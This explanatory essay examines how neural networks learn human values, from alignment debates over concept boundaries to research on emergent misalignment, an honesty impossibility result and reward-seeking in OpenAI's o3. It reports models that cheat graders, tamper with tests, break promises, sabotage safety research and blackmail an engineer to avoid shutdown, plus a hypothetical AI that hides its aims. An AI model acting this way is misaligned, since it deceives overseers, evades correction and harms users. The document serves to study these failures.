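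*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training which is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. It applies this result to honesty, showing that a system trained on an evaluator's judgments may learn to predict the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. The result holds for models of any size, but it does not establish that trained agents will pursue the wrong goal, only that they may.

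In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still used the coin agent as their example of goal misgeneralization. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to tell reliably whether and how AI systems' present capabilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of human control. Brown and Young's result about early goals gives researchers something more specific to look for, because developers also train large language models in stages and intend some later stages to shape the model's values. If earlier preferences persist in language models as they did in the mazes, a later stage could add the intended values without removing the old ones. Experiments that train language models on narrow tasks can test this more directly than maze experiments can.

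## Why might a network draw the boundary of a human value in the wrong place?

The agents in those games had goals that a simple program could recognize, such as coins, cheese and red crosses. No simple program can check whether an act was cruel or an apology sincere, so anyone who trains a system on cruelty or sincerity has to rely on human judgments. Some alignment researchers also think that the boundary of a value such as kindness may depend on what human minds are like, and that a network may work very differently inside.

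### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky made this argument in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to find the main source of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to match ours best where they only serve to predict the natural world. For instance, he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less agreement on concepts about what one can do with things, and least on what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own makeup.

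Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". People call a proof easy if they can follow it with little effort, which depends on the human mind as well as on the proof. An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, or only by whether it can predict them. He allowed that the concept might be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart anyway.

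He thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) are both heavily reflective. He thinks most people don't notice this because they mistake a boundary that comes from their own minds for one that exists in the world. Wentworth gave two examples of how values involve the people who hold them. People care about their own experiences, such as delight and pain, and they want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot whose only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the universe has to take itself into account only if it is blue.

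This is a milder position than Yudkowsky took in 2022, when he wrote that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". A commenter, Martin Randall, pointed out the difference but wasn't sure Yudkowsky had changed his mind, since one text was written as a rant and the other as part of a conversation.

Yudkowsky's argument resembles Dreyfus's point that what satisfies a learner affects which situations it treats as alike. On both accounts, a learner could know every fact about two cases and still not group them as we do, because the similarity we see depends partly on something in us. Yudkowsky is also more worried about a machine's concept of values than its concept of electrons, much as Dreyfus was more worried about everyday life than chess. But unlike Dreyfus, Yudkowsky expects that a machine could predict our world very well without being satisfied by the things that satisfy us.

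### If human concepts did not translate

Wentworth attributed to Yudkowsky the stronger view that an AI's concepts will be fundamentally alien, at least in the places that matter. Wentworth himself expects most human concepts to be natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that a wide range of learners would form. But he gave the opposite view a weight of about 10–20% and worked out what would follow if it were true.

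Wentworth imagines a world where people build AI systems far more powerful than themselves, and nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into these systems' own, perhaps because a translation would be too long to fit in the system. Nobody could then give such a system human values. Nor could anyone make it reliably do what people mean, because their words would have no exact counterpart in it. A system that aimed to keep humans around would try to keep whatever fitted its own concept of a human, and might replace us with something that also fitted but took fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough correlations with human concepts, which would break down in new situations. The system could work all this out too, so it would have a reason to hide its long-term aims. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom is a reasonable estimate in such a world.

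He calls this version oversimplified. The more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is very long, so designers would have to be very precise to get it into the system. If translations are mostly short, the usual approaches to alignment become possible again.

Wentworth imagined an AI that models the world as quantum fields to show that a system could be capable without using our concepts. Its model includes people, since it includes the physical events that make them up, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. A commenter objected that this AI would still need human concepts to answer questions in a physics exam. Wentworth replied that it could predict which answers the grader would mark as correct. He was playing devil's advocate, and said his own best guess did not conflict with the objection.

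Another commenter, dxu, explained where this AI would go wrong. While someone is there to approve or reject its plans, it can find out what people accept by predicting that person's reaction. When nobody is watching, there is no actual reaction to predict, so it must judge whether a human would accept the plan using whatever model of a human it learned in training. That model may match real people only in the situations that training covered.

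Ebenezer Dukakis asked dxu whether the problem was that the AI can't represent human values at all, or that it has many representations of them, most of them unsatisfactory, and nobody knows how to pick out a good one. Wentworth's extreme case is about the first problem. The second could arise even if the AI understood people perfectly.

### Can an outsider learn what people value?

Several replies to Wentworth's post give reasons to think an AI could represent human values. Lucius Bushnaq argued that anything that predicts people has to model them, and that an efficient way to do this is to treat them as pursuing goals. Human values would then appear in the AI as fairly explicit variables. Another commenter objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. Bushnaq answered that a good predictor would represent both, because what people say about themselves affects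 what they do. He also expected it to represent what people would value after more thought, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps someone predict students' mistakes.

David Jilk pointed out that an AI with no access to human concepts couldn't learn science from our books or equations. It would have to redo centuries of experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. An AI that understood enough of our concepts to use our science could probably learn our values too. This argument answers Wentworth's extreme case well, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky, who expects an AI to share our concept of an electron and still lack some of our concepts about ourselves.

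Dukakis addressed Yudkowsky's argument more directly. He thought he could learn to predict what an intelligent alien species values or finds easy to understand without using the parts of his mind that he uses to think about himself. Similarly, a commenter called kave noted that any reflective concept can be restated as a fact about the speaker. "Easy to understand" becomes "easy for a human to understand", which an AI can study like any other fact. Reflective concepts are therefore not impossible to learn, but the learner has to study people as well as the things they judge, and can't expect to find the boundary by examining its own reactions.

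People also differ from one another in their concepts. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say that a couple were never married while a neighbour says that they were. One commenter asked Yudkowsky whether two random people would also be dangerous to each other if one had enough power, since they attach slightly different concepts to phrases such as "be helpful". Another reader answered that human brains share roughly the same architecture, so people should differ much less from each other than from AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this makes it a matter of degree, and asked what reason there was to think that the difference between AIs and people is large enough to cause serious problems. None of the arguments above measures that difference.

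These replies concern what an AI could know. Bushnaq saw little reason to expect that an AI would by default pursue the values it represents. Yudkowsky separately doubted that current training methods can reliably point an AI at an intended goal, even if it has a concept that fits. He guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this, but Wentworth shared the doubt and said his own hopes didn't depend on such training.

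### McDowell's outsider

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an outsider can learn an evaluative concept. In his 1981 essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", John McDowell criticized the idea that calling an act courageous means noticing some plain fact about it and adding an attitude such as admiration. If that were so, someone could learn which acts a community calls courageous without trying to understand why its members admire them. McDowell thought this might be impossible, because the acts may have nothing in common that can be described without the concept of courage.

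Croom (2010) illustrates the point in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. Suppose we define courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. Someone who slaps every crying baby in a room to silence them so that he can read shows both qualities, but nobody would call this courageous. Adding that the act must not be foolish doesn't help, because deciding what is foolish is another evaluation. Roberts (2011) points out in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that McDowell's argument covers all evaluative concepts, including "good" and "wrong".

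The argument is a bigger problem for a network that has to learn courage from descriptions of courageous acts alone than for one that can also learn about the people who admire those acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of an anthropologist who wants to predict which people a community will call "chaste". The philosopher Bernard Williams, who supported McDowell's argument, thought the anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of the word. But imagining a moral outlook doesn't require accepting it. Bushnaq's predictor would do something similar, and might use "chaste" correctly without caring about chastity.

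Roberts also describes a weaker version of the claim. In this version, the acts do share a pattern in plain facts, but the pattern is so hard to detect that an outsider is very unlikely to find it without making the insiders' evaluations. The chances depend on the outsider, and a network that trains on millions of cases might find a pattern that no anthropologist could.

### Must there be a pattern?

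Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith thought there had to be a pattern in the plain facts that make acts right or wrong. Their paper *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) begins with how such facts change our moral judgments. We may judge an act wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking it saved a life, and wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result.

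Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the main argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Nobody can meet every case of a concept while learning it, yet after enough examples people can say whether a new activity is a game or a new act is wrong. They concluded that the cases must have something in common that people pick up. This need not be a single feature, since every game might have at least one of several features without any one of them belonging to all games. They thought it would be incredible for people to apply the word "right" so consistently if right acts had no non-moral features in common.

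Tsu is not convinced, because people could learn to handle new cases in other ways. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people took less time to identify robins as birds than to identify penguins as birds, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than something all birds share. People also reason by rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". McDowell's own answer, which is very close to Dreyfus's view, was that people who use a concept in the same way share a form of life, including a sense of humour, of what is outrageous and of "what is similar to what else".

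Tsu's best example is jade. People apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Whether the two count as alike depends on the metric of similarity. Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that right acts must be alike, but their principle rules nothing out unless they specify a metric, so Tsu asks which one they mean.

Even if they are right that a pattern exists, a network may not find it. Their argument starts from the fact that human learners extend a concept in the same way, but a different kind of learner could extend the same finite set of examples by another pattern, as with "green" and "grue". If McDowell is right instead, a network could still learn the concept by modelling the people who use it. So neither argument settles whether a network will put the boundary where people do.

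The debate also doesn't show that values are harder to learn than objects. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that the lack of an independent definition is common outside ethics. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of even "horse" or "red". Biologists classify parts of an organism by their form and development, although removing a gene may leave the same structure in place. Networks recognize horses very well without a definition, so the lack of one can't be what makes kindness hard to learn. Yudkowsky's argument needs the further claim that a value's boundary depends on human minds in ways that training doesn't reveal.

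### What is true, or what a judge would say is true

Training a system on people's judgments about a value is compatible with two goals, getting the value right and matching the judges. Such training seems natural if people's reactions help determine the value's boundary. The difference between the goals is easiest to see when the intended concept doesn't depend on people at all. The June 2026 paper *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* works out this difference for truth.

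In one of its examples, an agent learns to say whether pieces of code are correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Let Y be whether a piece of code is correct, D the agent's answer and E the engineer's label. The agent is truthful if D = Y, and honest if D is the value of Y that it considers most probable given what it observes. An agent can be one without the other. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time will sometimes honestly make a wrong call.

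The reward can't depend on Y directly if the engineer can't observe Y. It depends on the verdict instead:

reward = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

Honesty earns an agent this reward as long as the engineer is right. The agent can also earn the reward by answering with the most probable value of E, whatever it believes about the code. The paper calls an agent that does this an evaluation simulator.

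Suppose the agent sees 1,000 pieces of code in training and can work out both whether each one is correct and what the engineer will normally conclude. It would then earn the following rewards:

| Engineer's labels | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 10 pieces, all with one kind of bug | 990 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 10 pieces at random | 990 | 990 |

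The engineer's random mistakes give the simulator no advantage, because nobody can predict them and its best guess about the verdict is still the truth. But if the engineer always misses the same kind of bug, the simulator learns to call that code correct and earns more reward than the honest agent. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent could learn to predict, every agent that earns the most reward possible is an evaluation simulator, and is therefore dishonest about those cases. The proof assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward.

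The top row, where the engineer makes no mistakes, gives the more surprising result. Both agents earn full reward on every piece of code, so the rewards can't favour either. Suppose they then judge 100 new pieces with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest agent identifies all 100 as faulty, while the simulator calls them all correct. The paper's impossibility theorem generalizes this example to any evaluator who is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. It applies to training that doesn't favour any agent over another when both earn the highest possible reward.

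The proof requires only two reward functions, one that rewards truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both favour the same behaviour throughout training, but they favour different behaviour in at least one situation outside it. An agent that maximises the second function everywhere performs perfectly in training, so training could produce it.

The theorem assumes that training is indifferent between all the agents that score equally well. The paper's abstract omits this condition and states that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But real training is not indifferent, as the small network with shape and colour showed. It might favour honesty, for instance if reporting what is true were simpler than working out what an engineer would think. The theorem shows that correct labels cannot guarantee honesty by themselves.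 The paper suggests looking for methods that use a network's internal activity to provide feedback, which would give developers more information than its answers alone.

The theorem also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. These assumptions exclude the mismatch Wentworth imagined. Even an agent that shares all our concepts may learn the wrong one of two. This is an instance of the other problem Dukakis described, in which the right concept is available but nothing in the training picks it out.

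This makes Bushnaq's reply less reassuring. A system that models people in detail has what it needs both to understand their values and to be a good evaluation simulator. For a value such as kindness, matching human judges may come closer to the intended concept than it does for code, since what people find kind is part of what kindness is. But people's verdicts depend on how much they know, how carefully they think and whether someone has deceived them. A system that learned to match hurried raters would classify an act as kind whenever it looked kind to them, even if more thought would have changed their verdict.

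## How do language models extend what they are taught about good behaviour?

Researchers can use language models to test which concept a model learns when several fit the training examples. These models already use words such as "honest" and "cruel" much as people do. Researchers fine-tune a model, training it further on a small set of examples, and then look at what else has changed.

### Insecure code and bad advice

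In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every answer was code with a security flaw and no warning or comment. In one example, a function that copied a file also gave everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time.

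The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. The original model gave no harmful answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time. It advised a bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them woozy, and suggested hiring a hitman to someone who was fed up with their husband. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

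Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for security flaws, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. Someone who puts a flaw in another person's program looks malicious unless that person asked for it.

The models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training. The researchers also fine-tuned other models to comply with such requests, and those models complied but did not misbehave more widely.

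The effect doesn't depend on code. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned", after removing that instruction from the examples. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o gave harmful answers after training on these lists, but almost never after training on lists from a model without the instruction.

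The format of a question also affected the models' behaviour. Models trained on the number lists misbehaved most when a question was laid out like the training examples. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of harmful answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions could therefore miss the problem.

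More capable models were more susceptible to the effect, which occurred at a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1 and was nearly absent in weaker models. Other researchers found it in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion connection strengths, and it grew with size except in the Gemma family. They also produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Qureshi (2026), summarizing a mid-2026 interview with Owain Evans, who supervised the GPT-4o study, still describes stronger models as more vulnerable.

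Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers do not serve any one goal. The agent that ran past the coin, by contrast, consistently went right. They also acknowledge that answers to their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a network groups good and bad conduct than about what a capable system would do with a wrong goal.

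### A feature for a bad character

The leading explanation is that language models already contain features that represent kinds of character. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, and it can predict a villain's next line better if it represents what villains are like. Training on insecure code could then strengthen a feature for bad character, because a stronger feature makes the model more likely to produce such code. The same feature would also affect the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as medicine or marriage.

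Researchers at OpenAI looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler parts. They found "misaligned persona" features that became more active in the affected models. Increasing the activity of one of these features made a model misbehave more, and reducing it made the model misbehave less. This is evidence that the feature influences the misconduct, which a correlation alone would not show. Some affected models that write out their reasoning described themselves as having a "bad boy persona".

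A little further fine-tuning on good examples reversed the effect, even when those examples were unrelated to the original bad ones. According to Betley and colleagues, the OpenAI team found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. That fits the explanation, since a usually careful programmer who sometimes leaves a flaw seems fallible rather than malicious.

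If these features come from predicting text, they should exist before developers train a model to be an assistant. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a version of Qwen without that training. The model replied to every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application for it to complete. It often gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after fine-tuning on secure code. One reply was a script that displayed the words "join my cult". They treat the exact rates with caution because a bad answer was sometimes hard to tell from more insecure code. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, similarly thinks that developers mostly do not have to instil humanlike behaviour in assistants.

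The explanation does not show why training strengthens a broad feature when a narrow habit of writing bad code would fit the examples equally well. One possible reason, though nobody has shown it to be correct, is that the feature that starts stronger stays stronger, as with shape and colour in the small network. A feature for bad character that already affects many kinds of text may start out stronger than a habit the model would have to build.

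### A human distinction that spreads too far

The results are some evidence against the premise that a network's similarity metric differs from ours for things people value. After training on flawed code, GPT-4o gave answers that almost anyone would recognize as bad, whereas a network without a general concept of harm might have changed only how it wrote programs that looked like the training examples. Training on the same code also had a different effect when the user had asked for the flaws, so the effect did not depend only on how the code looked. This much agreement with human judgment is surprising if, as Yudkowsky's argument about reflective concepts suggests, the boundaries of values depend on human minds in ways that training does not reveal.

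But the researchers had not chosen the dimension along which the model changed. Their 6,000 examples were consistent with a rule to write insecure code, a rule to harm people who ask for help, and the behaviour of a villain. The researchers expected the model to learn only to write insecure code, and the result surprised other researchers too.

People would not extend the examples this far either. We might stop trusting a programmer who hid flaws in our software, but we would not infer that he admired Nazis, whereas some of the model's answers expressed such admiration. The model seems to distinguish good from bad much as people do, but to generalize from one kind of bad conduct to others much more readily. A system can therefore share our concept of bad conduct and still generalize from an example of it in a way we would not.

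The unintended dimension need not be moral. In a later paper, "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors", Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by giving the telegraph as a recent invention. Old bird names are harmless, so a developer checking the examples for harmful content would have found none. Qureshi reports Evans's more general warning that apparently ordinary training can change a model's personality, values and goals.

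What a model learns from examples also depends on the text it was trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. Brown and Young found a similar effect in their mazes, where an agent's first goal affected what it learned from a later one.

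Designers can also use documents about good conduct, which correspond roughly to the rules that Dreyfus and Dreyfus wanted a network to learn before experience. A model can learn from these documents without anyone having to define "good" in a program.

### Teaching good behaviour

If bad conduct spreads because a model has general features for character, good conduct should be able to spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to make good conduct spread. They worked with fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

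They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this helped only a little. The training helped much more when the assistant also explained its decision in terms of its values. Another dataset, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked as well with far less text. The table shows how often the model still chose the wrong action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word.

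| Further training | Amount of text | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with better reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. The model trained to give advice did better on an older version of these audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same problem. Its training included dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In the tank story, the researchers also tested their network on pictures too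 similar to its training pictures to expose the mistake.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this revision, the rate of wrong choices was 19%. They conclude that examples of good conduct are often not enough, and that a model also needs to learn why some actions are better than others.

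In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. This reduced the model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate test, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

What the model learned remained partly tied to the name Claude. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs in fiction would. This fits the idea that training changes a character the model can play. It also means that good training can fail when something about a situation leads the model to play a different character.

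OpenAI found that good conduct can spread through reinforcement learning too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model did better than one with only the usual training on 44 of 53 separate tests and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the conversations were only about health, the model also improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for cheating at programming.

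Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment with their own data and reproduced the core results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but found a much weaker effect on other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

OpenAI's data also gives some indication of how unified good conduct is in a model. If a single feature for good character governed everything, a model that did better than others on one test should usually do better on the rest. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many alignment tests and found an average correlation of 0.107, where 1 would mean that the models came in the same order on every test. This correlation is weak, though higher than chance would produce. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15%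 to 21% by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from noisy tests, but the figures still fit a limited shared tendency better than one broad distinction that determines how a model behaves everywhere.

Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His colleagues' successes are compatible with this. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data before they found ones that worked well, and their first, obvious attempt hardly helped. The experiments show that broad improvement is possible, but a developer can't assume that a new set of good examples will produce it.

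### Siding with the grader

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat because training rewards it. A model might, for example, tamper with the tests that check its code instead of writing code that works. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned reward hacking also began to misbehave in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research. The bad examples came from the models' own successful cheating, so nobody had to write them.

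One remedy is to tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The model should then be less likely to treat cheating as misconduct. Similarly, GPT-4o stayed well behaved when users had asked for insecure code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this remedy partial in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* because it can still lead to unwanted generalization.

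Their own experiments concern a model that may never get caught cheating. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's work. A model can earn high scores by working out what the grader rewards instead of doing what its developers intend, like the evaluation simulator in the previous section. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking and looked for it in real models.

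The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that took the grader's preference for granted. Stating the preference in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model could disbelieve it or recognize a test. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so they gave the model no such behaviour to imitate.

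Changing a model's beliefs about one party was not enough. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. A model might likewise follow a grader because it assumes that users want the same thing.

The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. Python has two common ways to build a list, a loop and a shorter form called a comprehension. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use comprehensions, the basic measure is

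gap = R₁ − R₂

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one whose choice does not depend on either. For most comparisons, the researchers replaced each share R with its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), to avoid understating changes in habits that are already very common or very rare. They tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

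They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The results of comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described OpenAI's leadership as opposed to the grader, so the leadership wanted honesty whenever the grader rewarded finishing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

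| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version could be very honest, but only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This choice was often explicit in its written reasoning. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model valued keeping promises.

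Explicit training in reward hacking had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, it increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results do not show that all reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. The o3 versions lacked the safety training that a released model would receive, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

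Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

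Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts during training. If they are all in one environment, a habit that works only there can earn a reward on every attempt. If they are spread evenly over 20 environments, that habit can earn a reward on only 50 attempts, but working out what the grader rewards may still earn one on all 1,000. Doing what the developers intend may do so too, provided the graders reward it, so variety alone does not favour the intended behaviour over working out what the grader rewards.

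Varying the coin's position solved the problem in CoinRun because the reward stayed with the coin. But when a model seeks reward by trying to please the grader, the grader still determines the score in every new environment. More environments can teach such a model to do what its developers intend only if some of them reward the intended action when the model expects the grader to reward something else.

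## Are there concepts that any capable learner would form?

Language models learn from human writing, so they could have learned their distinction between good and bad conduct from us. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects most human concepts to be natural abstractions, which a capable learner would form just by learning to predict the world, without human teachers. Dreyfus thought people agree on how to group things because they share brains, bodies and satisfactions, which a neural network lacks. If Wentworth is right, a network could still group many things as we do, because it learns about the same world.

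His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts:

1. The world allows compact summaries. A little information about one part of the world is enough to predict most of its effects elsewhere.
2. People use these summaries as their everyday concepts.
3. Many kinds of learner converge on the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle is nearly all anyone needs to predict how it will turn the other gears in a machine. Similarly, a mouse running from a cat doesn't need to know the position of each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon drowns out any effect they have on the mouse. The mouse does need to know where the cat is and which way it is going, as would anything else the cat hunted.

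There could be good summaries of the world that many learners never use. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that criticizes the hypothesis, compares this to general relativity, which may be the correct way to think about gravity even though some intelligent agents will never arrive at it, perhaps because they don't care about gravity or find the mathematics too hard.

### Two conditions on a concept

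*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states part of the hypothesis in exact mathematical terms. A latent is a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations, such as a coin's probability of landing heads.

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. Call the first 1,000 results X₁, the other 1,000 X₂ and the bias Λ. Wentworth and Lorell's first condition, mediation, is that the two parts are independent given the latent:

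P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias meets this condition. If nobody knows the bias, 700 heads in the first batch are a good reason to expect about 700 in the second. But once someone knows that the bias is 0.7, the first batch doesn't improve their prediction of the second.

The other condition, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

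The bias meets this condition only approximately, since 1,000 tosses reveal it to within about three percentage points. The theory allows for this by measuring how much uncertainty about the latent remains after seeing one part. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a single fair toss. If each part is only one toss and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two tosses are correlated, agreeing two thirds of the time, but neither reveals much about the bias.

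A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a container. A thermometer in any small region gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, knowing the exact motion of the molecules in one region barely helps us predict their motion in a distant one.

### Translating one learner's concept into another's

The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, whose models may contain different latents. It assumes that they divide their observations into the same two parts, that they assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in those parts, and that each learner's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

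One direction of the proof is simple. Given Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so his latent must contain everything the parts have in common. That includes Alice's natural latent, because she can work it out from either part. Bob's latent must therefore determine hers.

For the other direction, Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, she must then be able to work it out from X₁ alone. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must satisfy redundancy, which means she can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

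In the coin example, suppose Alice thinks in terms of bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. Bob has no concept of bias. He counts the heads in the first batch and uses a formula that gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads after k heads in n tosses. Alice's reasoning gives the same probability. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both put it at 701/1,002, or about 0.70. Their concepts are different, but Alice can work out the bias to within a few percentage points from Bob's count.

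The translation can fail if Alice's latent doesn't satisfy redundancy. Suppose it consists of the bias and the result of the first toss. The two batches are still independent given this latent, and her predictions still match Bob's. But if Bob's latent is just the bias, nobody can work out from it how the first toss landed.

Wentworth and Lorell also calculated the size of the errors in a similar case. They considered whether a batch has more heads than tails, instead of the coin's bias. Two batches of 1,000 tosses nearly always agree on this unless the coin is almost fair. Someone who has seen one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. The theory then guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

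### What the theorem leaves open

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions excludes the cases that worried the Dreyfuses, in which two networks agree on every training example but differ on new ones. It also excludes the case where one person expects the next emerald to be green and another expects it to be grue. The theorem shows that learners who already expect the same things can translate certain concepts, but it doesn't explain why their expectations would come to match.

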